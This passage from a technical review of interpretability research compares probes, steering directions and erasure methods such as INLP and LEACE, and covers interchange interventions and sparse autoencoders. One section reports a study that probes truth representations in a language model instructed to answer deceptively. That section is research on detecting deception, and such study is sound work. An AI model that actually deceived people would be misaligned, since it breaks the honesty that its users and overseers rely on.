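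This ordering was the most stable result. The researchers repeated the measurements at ten layers in each model, giving 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the range of best steering directions lay further toward the mean difference than the range of best probes, though the two ranges overlapped in four. The exception was truthfulness in an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer at all. For a third concept, whether the model is unable to answer a question, the probe steered almost as strongly as the mean difference in Qwen and Gemma, and somewhat less strongly in Llama.

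A direction can change a variable that it predicts poorly. In Gemma, the mean-difference direction steered both truthfulness and sentiment, although as a probe its AUROC was only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment.

The weakness of the truthfulness probe also suggests that the later layers do not read truthfulness with the probe's weights. If they did, a push along those weights would change the reading more than an equally long push in any other direction. The limit on side effects also allowed pushes near the probe's direction to be 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as those along the mean difference. In that case, the probe should have beaten the mean difference easily, but it did worse in all three models.

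Sadeghi and Becker tried the opposite assumption, that only the part of a push that lies along the mean difference matters. The predicted effects correlated with the measured ones at 0.91 to 1.00 across the family. However, the predicted effects were too low for Gemma and for intermediate sentiment directions in the other two models, so other parts of the push must also contribute.

All these directions were computed with a formula, and probes trained by gradient descent may behave differently. The truthfulness score also measures changes in likelihoods, which can occur without changing the model's answer.

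### Moving directions from one model to another

Probes and encoding directions also transform differently. If an invertible matrix A turns every activation h into Ah, an encoding direction u becomes Au, but a probe w must become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same readings. The two rules agree only for rotations and reflections.

Sadeghi and Becker used this distinction to carry directions between models. They fitted linear maps from each model's activations to those of the others on neutral text, then moved each mean difference with the forward map and each probe with the transpose of the reverse map. Probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of their above-chance AUROC. Mean differences kept 44 to 93 per cent of their steering effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases. These percentages measure different things, and AUROC falls little when a nearly perfect probe gets slightly worse. On a scale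 without a ceiling, probes did better in 9 of 12 cases.

Using the wrong rule to move a direction between models made a much larger difference. When the researchers moved Gemma's mean difference to Llama and Qwen as if it were a probe, it had almost no steering effect. When they moved it as an encoding direction, it had 62 to 81 per cent of the effect of the target model's own mean difference.

### An average of probes that steers

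Probe weights can sometimes steer a model well. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a developer's instructions conflict with the user's, such as when the developer asks for answers in JSON and the user asks for plain text. Llama-3.1-8B followed the developer in only 10 per cent of such trials.

The researchers trained probes to predict, just before the model answered, which side of a conflict between instructions it would follow. A discriminant was 97 per cent accurate, a logistic probe 92 per cent and the mean difference 81 per cent, each at its best layer. The mean difference was therefore only one percentage point more accurate than a classifier given just the wording of the prompts and which instructions were in conflict. The three vectors were far from parallel, with an average absolute cosine of 0.30 between the discriminant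 and the logistic probe and 0.02 between the discriminant and the mean difference.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested steering on four of the conflicts and counted how often the model followed the developer in answers that were not broken, for instance by endless repetition. The discriminant separated the two outcomes best, but steering with it raised this rate only from 13.2 to 15.6 per cent and caused refusals and repetition. The researchers call this vector a "mass-mean" direction, but it is the mean difference multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix, so its failure agrees with what Sadeghi and Becker found. The result is not evidence against steering with the plain mean difference, which Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not try.

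An average of four logistic probes, one for each conflict, worked much better, raising the rate to 53 per cent at its best strength. At a lower strength, the average reached 39.5 per cent, while the separate probes reached 11 to 26 per cent.

A possible explanation is that each probe contains weights that cancel variation specific to its own conflict. Averaging would shrink these weights and preserve what the four probes have in common. The study didn't test this. A single probe trained on all the conflicts together steered less well than the average, although the two vectors pointed in similar directions. The researchers suggest that the conflicts with the largest differences in activation dominated this single probe.

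The improvement was also uneven. Each conflict has two versions, depending on which side gives which instruction, and the average had almost no effect in two of the eight versions. In the conflict about verb tense, the scoring program checked mainly for past-tense verbs and sometimes counted future-tense answers as present tense, so scoring errors may account for part of the measured gain there.

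### Features that align with a truth probe

A probe direction can affect the output even if most of the features aligned with it do not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to answer deceptively and asked it to judge factual statements as true or false. The probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, and removing its direction from the activations changed the model's answer on 18.1 per cent of statements.

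This probe comes from a regression that predicts the activations from the labels, which makes it a pattern in Haufe and colleagues' sense. The researchers also considered a logistic probe, but its largest weights depended too much on the penalty used in training. Only about 4 of the top 30 features of a logistic probe trained with a strong penalty were also in the top 30 of one trained without a penalty, although both classified the training data with at least 98 per cent accuracy.

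Tiwari and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features. They ranked these features by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to the feature. The two top-16 lists shared 2 features, and the two top-200 lists shared 22. These overlaps were well above chance, but the rank correlation over all features was only 0.10.

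They then removed several groups of 16 features and compared the effects:

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for alignment and activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features most aligned with the probe changed its reading three times as much as those high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. Removing a larger set of 54 features high in both rankings changed 27 per cent of answers, compared with 6 per cent for features high only in the probe's ranking. The model still answered "True" or "False" in every case, so the changes don't reflect a general breakdown.

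Alignment alone is a poor guide partly because it ignores how active a feature is. A feature's contribution to the probe's reading is proportional to its activity times its alignment. The group in the first row was selected using both, and it changed the most answers. The probe can therefore help find features that affect the output, but ranking features by alignment alone omits their activity.

Sensitivity to small changes alone was no better a guide, because removing a feature is a large change and a highly sensitive feature may be almost inactive. Removing the shared features also did not make the model more truthful. In a test on 800 statements, 90 answers changed, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent.

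The difference between the groups was smaller when the researchers used one half of the statements to rank the features and the other half to test the effect of removing them. Removing features high in both rankings then changed 12.2 per cent of answers, and removing those high only in the probe's ranking changed 8.5 per cent. All these results come from one layer of one model and one sparse autoencoder, whose features reproduce the activations only approximately.

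## Removing a variable to test whether the network uses it

A linear probe may still read size perfectly from the disc network's activations even if the later layers compute their output from brightness alone. To find out whether a network uses a decodable variable, a researcher has to change the activations and observe the output. One way is to erase the variable, which should change the output if the output depends on it. It is difficult to erase the variable completely without erasing anything else.

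### Properties that a task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one version of the task, they kept only sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help the network choose an answer. They trained probes with one hidden layer to tell past from present tense. In one recurrent network, the probe was 82.8 per cent accurate, compared with 82.9 per cent when the network had learned from an equally large sample of ordinary data. Chance was 50 per cent.

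Much of this information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When the networks learned their word vectors from scratch, accuracy fell to 63.1 per cent for past-tense training and 63.8 per cent for ordinary training. Tense was still decodable above chance, about equally well whether or not it varied in the training data.

Holding tense constant in training does not prove that the network ignores it, because training never penalised the network for reacting to tense. In a second experiment that avoids this problem, the network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. Probes detected the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks encoded it less.

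*Much Easier Said Than Done* reports a similar mismatch in four image classifiers. Removing the units that linear probes rank as most important reduced performance only slightly, and sometimes not at all. A unit's average activity combined with its selectivity for a class predicted the loss better than the probes' ranking did, much as Tiwari and colleagues found for the features of a language model.

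### Iterative nullspace projection

Changing an activation h in a direction perpendicular to a probe's weights w does not change the probe's output. These directions make up the probe's nullspace. Replacing h with h − (w·h)w/‖w‖² keeps only the part of h in the nullspace, so the probe gives the same output for every input.

After one probe's direction is projected out, a new probe may still predict the variable from what is left. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) therefore use iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They train a probe, project out its direction, train another probe on the result, and continue until no linear probe beats guessing the most common class. Each round removes one dimension if the variable has two values, and can remove one dimension per value if it has many.

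In a test of iterative nullspace projection (INLP) on word vectors for strongly male-associated and female-associated words, a linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly before erasure. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3 per cent, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0 per cent. INLP removes information that linear classifiers can read, but it is not guaranteed to remove information that nonlinear ones can.

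### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test whether the language model BERT uses grammatical properties to predict words. They erased a property from BERT's final activations, passed the edited activations to its output layer, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

Any large change to the activations can hurt performance, so the experiment includes two controls. The first removes the same number of randomly chosen directions. If that hurts performance as much, the experiment provides no evidence that the network uses the property. The second gives the property's true labels back to the model and retrains its output layer. If accuracy doesn't recover, iterative nullspace projection (INLP) must have removed something besides the property.

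For coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, INLP removed 264 directions. This lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94.1 to 61.9 per cent, while removing random directions lowered it only to 89.7 per cent. Restoring the part-of-speech labels raised it to 97.3 per cent. The initial accuracy was high because BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, removing the INLP directions lowered accuracy from 57.0 to 33.3 per cent, while removing random directions lowered it only to 54.6 per cent. Accuracy fell most on function words. It dropped from 78 to 4 per cent on conjunctions, but only from 43 to 34 per cent on nouns.

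A probe on BERT's final activations could also predict whether a word began a phrase, with 85.1 per cent accuracy against 59.3 per cent for guessing. After this property was erased, BERT predicted words with 94.2 per cent accuracy, slightly better than before. The output layer therefore did not need the property to predict words, though earlier layers may still have used it.

The result is much harder to interpret for grammatical relations between words, such as subject and object. INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and accuracy fell to 7.1 per cent. Removing random directions instead lowered it to 12.3 per cent, so most of the drop would have happened whichever directions the researchers removed.

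### Which direction to remove

The two-direction code, h = a·u + b·v, shows why INLP can do so much damage. In the earlier example, u = (1, 0), v = (0.8, 0.6), there is no noise, and a and b are independent with variance 1. The aim is to erase a and keep b.

The exact probe for a is perpendicular to v, so projecting out its direction leaves only the component along v, which is 0.8a + b. This mixture still predicts a with an R² of 0.64/1.64, or 0.39, while the R² for b falls from 1 to 0.61. A second round of INLP has to remove the only remaining direction, which also erases b.

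Projecting out u, the direction that encodes a, leaves (0, 0.6b). This removes a, and a probe can still read b exactly. But a unit that reads the activation along v outputs only 0.36b, because the projection also removed the part of v that lies along u. The fraction of b that remains in this output is sin²θ, where θ is the angle between u and v, so at cosθ = 0.99 it would be only 0.02.

Neither method simply subtracts a·u, which would leave b·v untouched. LEACE, described below, does exactly this in the two-direction code:

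| Erasure | R² for a | R² for b | Exact readout of b outputs | Unit reading along v outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | b | 0.8a + b |
| Probe direction for a | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.8a + b | 0.8a + b |
| Encoding direction u | 0 | 1 | b | 0.36b |
| LEACE | 0 | 1 | b | b |

Suppose the network's output is the exact readout of b, so it doesn't use a. Projecting out the probe direction for a changes this output from b to 0.8a + b. A researcher would conclude that the network had been using a, but the output depends on a only after the erasure. The output of the unit that reads along v does depend on a, but the same projection leaves it unchanged, so the researcher would wrongly conclude that the unit doesn't use a. If u and v were orthogonal, all three methods would agree and leave b intact.

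### LEACE

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) starts from a condition for complete linear erasure. No linear predictor can beat a constant guess under any convex loss if and only if every class has the same average activation, or equivalently, every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with the labels.

One half of the proof uses the fact that, with a convex loss, replacing every activation with its class average never increases a linear predictor's average loss. If all classes have the same average, the predictor then receives identical inputs and can only make a constant guess, so its loss on the original activations can't be lower than that of the best constant guess.

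Many transformations satisfy the condition. LEACE is the affine transformation (a linear map plus a constant) that satisfies it while changing the activations least, measured by mean squared distance. It first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, then projects out the directions that covary with the labels, and finally undoes the rescaling. For a single variable this comes to

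h − (w·(h − μ))·p,

where μ is the average activation, w is the least-squares probe and p is the pattern computed from that probe, which estimates the encoding direction. LEACE thus measures the variable with the probe and subtracts it along the pattern. In the two-direction code this removes a·u and leaves b·v.

LEACE removes at most one dimension for a variable with two values. Belrose and colleagues report that it removed 17 dimensions for 18 parts of speech in BERT, whereas 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left the parts of speech decodable. The methods also gave different results for where BERT uses parts of speech, with INLP doing the most harm at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect at layer 11 when they compared INLP with removing random directions, so INLP's peak at layer 6 probably reflects general damage.

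Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the BERT experiments with both methods. Word-prediction accuracy was 94.1 per cent before erasure:

| Property erased | INLP | Random, as many as INLP | LEACE | Random, as many as LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
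| Fine part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

With INLP, removing random directions hurt performance more than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties. With LEACE, removing the targeted directions hurt more for all three, which supports the original conclusion that BERT uses these properties. But the effects are much smaller with LEACE, where erasing grammatical relations lowers performance by about 7 points instead of 85.

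They also tested mean projection, an orthogonal projection that removes the differences between class averages. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues had found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) that one such projection hides gender in word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbs other words less. In BERT, mean projection lowered accuracy more than LEACE did for all three properties, for example to 79.5 per cent for grammatical relations. The two-direction code may explain this, since mean projection corresponds to projecting out u, which weakens b for units that read along v.

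### Correlated variables

Damage to other variables can make an unused variable look used. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that this is likely whenever the erased variable correlates with the task. They prove that a maximum-margin probe can give weight to task features even if the variable has its own coordinates that are enough to classify it perfectly. This happens if the task features help separate the examples nearest the boundary, because using them widens the margin. The first round of INLP then mixes the variable with the task features, as in the second row of the table for the two-direction code.

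To test this, they trained classifiers not to use a variable by keeping it constant in the training data, then erased it. Erasing it should not have affected these classifiers. In one synthetic task, the classifier had to detect number words in sentences, and using INLP to erase sentence length eventually reduced its accuracy to chance. With real text, the classifier judged whether two sentences contradicted each other, and erasing the presence of negation words reduced it to guessing at every level of correlation except zero. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that these classifiers used the erased variable.

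Stopping INLP early does not solve the problem. In the synthetic task, when the two labels agreed on 80 per cent of examples, erasure made a classifier that had ignored sentence length depend on it. By the time accuracy began to drop, changing the length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

LEACE does not use the maximum-margin probe, but it still removes whatever correlates with the labels. If a and b have a correlation of 0.5 in the two-direction code, LEACE leaves (b − 0.5a)·v, and the best R² for b falls from 1 to 0.75. No other linear erasure could do better on these data, because whatever remains must be uncorrelated with a and so cannot capture the quarter of b's variance that a predicts. SPLINCE, a variant that *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) analyses, preserves the covariance between the activations and the task label, but the same limit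 on R² applies.

Researchers can avoid this problem by fitting LEACE on balanced data, where a and b are independent. LEACE then learns to subtract only a·u, and continues to do so on inputs where a and b correlate. On those inputs, a probe can still partly predict a from b, as it should if the network encodes b. This solution only works for variables that researchers have thought to balance.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, propose measuring directly whether an intervention changed its target completely and left another variable alone. They do this with separate "validation probes" trained on balanced data. In BERT, they intervened on whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, and checked whether the grammatical number of another noun just before the verb was left unchanged. Every method showed a tradeoff between these two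 goals, and none was reliable in all layers.

Methods that switched the subject's number to the opposite value were more reliable at every layer than methods that erased it. Canby and colleagues conclude that the criticism made by Kumar, Tan and Sharma applies mainly to erasure, not to interventions in general. The erasure methods they compared were INLP and RLACE, an earlier method that searches for a small subspace to remove, so the result does not show how well LEACE would have done.

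### Surviving traces and backup pathways

Incomplete erasure can cause the opposite error, making a variable that the network uses look unused. LEACE does not guarantee that a nonlinear readout will fail, and the later layers of a network are nonlinear. Suppose that a takes the values −1 and 1, and that the activation is a·u when b is 0 and −a·u when b is 1. If a and b are independent and each variable's two values are equally common, both values of a have the same average activation. LEACE then removes nothing, although a later layer with access to b can read a perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes erasure over a whole dataset from erasure within each class of the task. If b were the task label here, erasure within each class would remove this information about a, because the two values of a have different averages once b is fixed. But neither kind of erasure guarantees the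 other. If a correlates with the task label, its two values can have equal averages within every class but different averages over the whole dataset.

Canby and colleagues partly answer the objection that erasure can leave nonlinear traces of a variable. A newly trained classifier's ability to recover the variable from those traces matters for privacy, but a test of use concerns the existing network. The traces affect that network's output only if its later layers already respond to them. If erasure changes the output, surviving traces cannot account for the change. If the output doesn't change, the network may still be using traces that the erasure missed.

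Networks can also restore a variable after its removal. When Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from any one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. The later layers could recover the parts of speech from the information that remained.

Belrose and colleagues address this by applying LEACE at every layer. They start at the first layer and fit each later eraser to activations that the earlier ones have already changed. Erasing parts of speech this way raised the prediction loss of the language model LLaMA-7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69.

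Repeated erasure can disrupt more than the target variable. Erasing part-of-speech information from Pythia-12B in this way raised its loss from 0.62 to 3.20 bits, above the 2.66 bits of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. Losing part-of-speech information alone should not make a model worse than one that ignores context, so the erasure probably also pushed activations outside the range that later layers had learned to process.

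### Activations outside their usual range

Even a single projection can produce an activation that no real input would cause. If the discs have sizes around 5 and a projection sets the size component to 0, the later layers receive a disc unlike any in training. LEACE subtracts only the deviation from the average, which sets every disc to size 5. This is less extreme, but it can still pair that size with other properties in unusual combinations.

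Removing random directions is the standard control for such effects, but it is a weak control for precise methods. In Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' experiment, removing 12 random directions from BERT lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 points. A random direction in 768 dimensions contains 1/768 of the variance on average, while the directions that separate parts of speech may contain far more. If so, removing them changes the representation more, regardless of what they represent. A fairer control would match the size of the change as well as the number of directions.

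### A readable variable that did not move choices

In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied the finding from economics that people tend to take more risks after a loss that is still open, such as a fall in the price of a share they hold, than after one they have settled. The researchers gave the language model Gemma 3 4B pairs of scenarios that differed in whether an outcome was open or settled, and used the mean difference between the activations at layer 18 as a direction. The settled scenario scored higher along this direction in 91 per cent of 756 held-out pairs.

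They then steered the model along the direction while it chose a bet of 1 to 1,000 francs. The median change was zero at every strength. The average bet rose by 7 to 15 francs whether they pushed towards "settled" or towards "open", so which way they pushed made no consistent difference. Within pairs, the size of the difference in activation barely correlated with the difference in bets (r = 0.07).

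This is good evidence that pushing along the direction doesn't control bets, but weaker evidence that the model's bets don't depend on whether an outcome is settled. When Walsh and Barkett asked the model to label the scenarios, a strong push towards "settled" raised the share of "settled" labels only from 14 to 20 per cent, so the push may hardly have changed whether the model treated an outcome as settled. They also tested only one layer and one token position, and did not try erasing the direction.

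### A direction that matters but does not set the answer

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, asked eight language models about imaginary worlds that contradict common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe recovered the answer supported by the stated evidence in at least 96.9 per cent of cases, but the models' own Yes or No answers were right in only 35 to 52.5 per cent.

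One experiment tested whether Qwen2.5-7B used the readable information by measuring how much the model's next-word predictions differed between paired questions with cause and effect swapped. Projecting out one direction in layer 27 reduced this difference by 96 per cent. Projecting out a random direction had no effect, while removing a direction fitted to nonsense questions reduced the difference by 32 per cent and LEACE reduced it by 22 per cent.

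The direction therefore affects the output, but it may represent more than the answer. The researchers chose it because it captured the largest differences between the activations for paired questions, including differences due to wording. Removing it would make the model's predictions for the two questions more alike, whatever those differences represented. LEACE targets the label itself and had a much smaller effect, which is consistent with this interpretation.

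Moving the activation along the direction did not reliably change the answers, and accuracy shifted by at most 2.5 points. Copying the whole layer-27 activation from a matched common-sense question corrected 57 per cent of the wrong answers. This may be because the copied activation contains the other question's answer at that depth.

Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy also depended on the question format. It was 98.8 per cent when the model chose between two causal arrows labelled A and B, but 26.3 per cent when it answered the same questions with Yes or No. A network can thus use information for one kind of output and not for another, so a claim that a network uses a variable has to specify the output.

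### A readable direction that did give control

Language identity gives a clearer positive result. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, computed the principal components of a model's activations for parallel texts in two languages and chose the component that best separated them. Pushing Qwen 3.5-2B along this direction at layer 18 made it answer English prompts in Chinese, with 99.4 per cent of the characters in Chinese script. A random push of the same length gave 2.7 per cent. Steering in the opposite direction reduced the share of Chinese characters to 0.1 per cent, while a random push left it at 86.6 per cent. Because the random pushes were as large as the steering pushes, general disruption cannot explain the switch.

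Steering also switched between English and Spanish, which share an alphabet, and worked in Llama-3.2-1B. The layers where it worked best depended on the model, the languages and the direction of the switch.

When Qwen was answering in Chinese, erasing the same direction from an early or middle layer left the share of Chinese characters at its usual 89 per cent. Only erasing it at the last layer had a large effect, lowering the share to 18 per cent and shifting the answers towards English. Srivastav suggests that the model encodes language partly redundantly, so other directions can replace the one erased. A researcher who had tried only erasure at layer 18 would have concluded that the model does not use this direction, although pushing along it at that layer changes the language of the whole answer.

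## Replacing one variable while checking the others

Erasing a variable can show that a network uses it, but not that the variable can be changed without affecting other variables. To test that, a researcher gives the variable a specific new value. Outputs that depend on the variable should change to match the new value, and all other outputs should stay the same.

### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention takes the new value from another input. The researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, copies the part of the source activation thought to carry the variable into the base run, and lets the later layers finish. That part is usually a subspace. If the rows of W are perpendicular unit vectors that span it, the new activation is

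h_new = h_base + WᵀW(h_source − h_base).

The new activation matches the source inside the subspace and the base in every perpendicular direction.

To predict the output, researchers write a causal model, a small algorithm with named variables that might describe how the network solves the task. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the theory for comparing such models with networks. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms and variables in language models, gives an example from addition. Its causal model has a variable for carrying the one, which is 1 for the base input 17 + 25 and 0 for the source input 30 + 47. Setting this variable to 0 in the base run changes the causal model's answer from 42 to 32. If the network also answers 32 after the copy, this pair supports the hypothesis. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs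 on which the network and the causal model agree.

For the carry variable, the highest accuracy was 44 per cent in Gemma-2-2B, which was no better than chance, and 65 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. The models may not compute a carry, or they may represent it nonlinearly.

Overlapping directions make this kind of copying inaccurate. Take the code h = a·u + b·v again, with u = (1, 0) and v = (0.8, 0.6). The base has a = 1 and b = 1, and the source has a = 3 and b = 5. Replacing only a should give a = 3 and b = 1:

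| Method | New a | New b |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole activation | 3 | 5 |
| Copy along the encoding direction u | 6.2 | 1 |
| Copy along the probe direction for a | 3 | −0.6 |
| Read a with the probe, write the change along u | 3 | 1 |

Copying along one direction uses the same vector for reading and writing. Reading along u also picks up some of b from the source, and writing along the probe direction changes b. Copying along a single direction in this plane can replace a alone only if u and v are perpendicular. The method in the last row works because it reads with one vector and writes with another, as LEACE does when it erases a variable.

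But a clean replacement doesn't prove that the code is factored. In the joint disc code, suppose a researcher copies size from a large, bright disc into a small, dim one, along the difference between the average activations for large and small discs. The result is (½, −½, ½, ½). The exact probes correctly read this as large and dim. But the probe for the XOR of size and brightness returns 0, whereas a real large, dim disc gives 1. Checking only size and brightness would therefore miss the error.

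### Learning which subspace to copy

In a real network, nobody knows the right subspace in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it from examples of what the intervention should do. The researcher chooses a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions k, and starts with k random perpendicular vectors as the rows of W. For each pair of inputs, the procedure copies the activation's component in the subspace from one input's run to the other's, then compares the network's output with the causal model's prediction. Gradient descent adjusts W to make that prediction more likely, while the network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then tests the learned subspace on new pairs.

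DAS looks for a subspace that changes the output, while a probe looks for one that predicts the variable. But the basic version of DAS trains only on outputs that should change, so it isn't penalized for copying other variables too.

### Countries, continents and languages

In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether such methods can separate facts about the same thing. For example, the language model Llama2-7B can name a city's country, continent and language. The researchers copied part of the activation for "Tokyo" into a prompt about Paris, at the last token of the city's name. If this replaced only the continent, the model should place Paris in Asia but still answer that people there speak French.

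They scored each attempt in three ways:

- Cause is the share of prompts about the target attribute for which the answer changes to the source city's value.
- Isolation is the share of prompts about other attributes for which the answer stays the same, averaged over those attributes.
- Disentangle is the average of Cause and Isolation.

A method that changes nothing gets a Cause score near 0 and an Isolation score near 100, so a Disentangle score of about 50 does not show that a method works. Copying the whole activation scored 40.5. The table shows results on cities, people and other entities not used for training. The last three columns give Cause, then Isolation, for cities.

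| Method | Disentangle, all entity types | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 48.8 | 21 / 89 | 56 / 38 | 48 / 45 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 15 / 83 | 70 / 40 | 5 / 92 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 86 / 67 | 84 / 30 | 74 / 36 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 69 / 92 | 66 / 83 | 52 / 86 |

Probes and sparse autoencoders scored about the same as making no change. The probe method was adversarial and looked for a subspace whose removal makes the attribute hard for a linear classifier to predict. Ordinary linear probes predicted the continent of an unseen city with 96 per cent accuracy, but copying the adversarial probe's subspace changed the model's answer about the continent only 21 per cent of the time. The two figures are for activations at different layers (7 and 16), but the adversarial probe's subspace may still have missed other directions that also encode the continent.

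DAS changed the target much more reliably but often changed other attributes as well. The multi-task version also trains on prompts whose answers should stay the same. This raised the Isolation score for country from 30 to 83 and lowered its Cause score from 84 to 66.

All five supervised methods had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude, while language and continent could be separated. Such a failure doesn't prove that the subspaces overlap. If later layers work out a city's language from its country, replacing the country should change the language too, even if the two are encoded orthogonally. The benchmark also requires the continent to stay the same when Paris's country is changed to Japan, which is only reasonable if the model stores the continent separately.

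High scores would not prove that the subspaces are orthogonal. The researchers learned and tested a separate subspace for each attribute, and for most attributes the best DAS subspaces had 512 or 2,048 of the 4,096 dimensions. At most two 2,048-dimensional subspaces can be mutually orthogonal in a space of that size.

The same attributes can also look entangled or separate depending on the layer where a researcher intervenes. For the country subspace that multi-task DAS found, Isolation rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

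### Later comparisons

The MIB benchmark repeated the city test on newer models. Half of its prompts ask about the replaced attribute and half about another, so doing nothing again scores about 50. These are the accuracies for Gemma-2-2B at its best layer, in per cent:

| What the researchers copied | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 85 | 67 | 70 |
| Selected coordinates of the activation | 71 | 65 | 58 |
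| Selected sparse-autoencoder features | 72 | 56 | 59 |
| Whole activation | 62 | 57 | 56 |

DAS did best again, and sparse-autoencoder features were no better overall than the activation's original coordinates. DAS has an advantage in this comparison because it can build directions to fit the causal model, while the other methods can only choose among existing coordinates or features.

Some variables were much easier to replace than facts about cities. In multiple-choice questions, the causal model first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. At the best layer of each of three models, DAS was 91 to 100 per cent accurate at replacing the position.

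*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) adapted the RAVEL test to compare more than 200 sparse autoencoders of seven types. The best type was the Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns features at several levels of detail. Most other types got worse on measures of concept detection and disentanglement as the number of features grew. A supervised method that combined multi-task DAS with learned feature selection scored 0.87 on the RAVEL test, and the researchers treat this score as an approximate upper limit for the autoencoders.

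Larger autoencoders may split concepts into narrower features. A related problem, called absorption, arises when one concept implies another, as India implies Asia. Sparse autoencoders are trained to use as few features as possible, so one may learn a feature for India and another for "Asia except India". Copying only the second feature would then replace the continent for most Asian cities but not for Mumbai.

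### Separate features with shared effects

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller and colleagues measured side effects on every labelled concept, using the generated sentences described earlier. Each sentence had a voice (active or passive), a tense (past or present), a sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and a subject domain (news, science, fantasy or other), for a total of eleven values. Linear probes identified each value almost perfectly and did no better than chance on values of the other concepts.

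The sparse autoencoders also did well on most scores in DCI-ES, an extension of DCI. Disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness (how simple a probe can be and still recover a concept) were high. Completeness was low because each concept was spread over many features, and probes usually stopped improving only after about ten features. These scores suggested that steering a feature might change its own concept too little but would seldom change others.

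To test this, Mueller and colleagues found the feature that correlated best with each value, set it to five times its highest activity in the training data, and used probes on the last layer to measure the change in all eleven values. They summarised the changes with two ratios:

selectivity = effect of a feature on its own value / total effect of that feature on values of other concepts

independence = effect on a value of its own feature / total effect on that value of features for other concepts.

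All effects are absolute changes in log-odds. A perfectly selective feature would have an infinite score, and a score of 1 means that the side effects add up to the intended effect. The table gives average scores for three types of autoencoder when the training data had little correlation between concepts:

| Autoencoder | Independence, Pythia-70M | Selectivity, Pythia-70M | Independence, Gemma-2-2B | Selectivity, Gemma-2-2B |
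|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Top-K | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Sparse shift | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

A selectivity of 0.3 means that the side effects add up to 3.3 times the intended effect. Changing one value can disturb seven to nine values of other concepts, so the average side effect is 0.4 to 0.5 times the intended effect. These figures somewhat exaggerate the problem, because a single change of domain shifts the scores of several domain values at once. Some individual features did much better than average, with selectivity as high as 1.01 in the low-correlation tests. Training on more strongly correlated concepts did not consistently lower selectivity.

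The high disentanglement scores are compatible with these results because they measure when a feature is active, whereas steering depends on the direction the autoencoder writes into the activation and on how later layers respond to it. Mueller and colleagues also tried choosing the features with the greatest estimated influence on the last-layer probes, which made the effects larger but slightly less selective.

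The experiment has limits. Setting a feature to five times its usual maximum may produce activations that the later layers don't normally receive. The researchers also steered with autoencoder features, so the results don't show how selective steering along the nearly perfect probes' directions would have been.

### Why additive effects are not selective

Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. The sum predicted the joint effect with an R² of 0.98 to 1.00. They call features with this property disjoint. They had expected strong correlations in the training data to weaken the property, but this did not happen.

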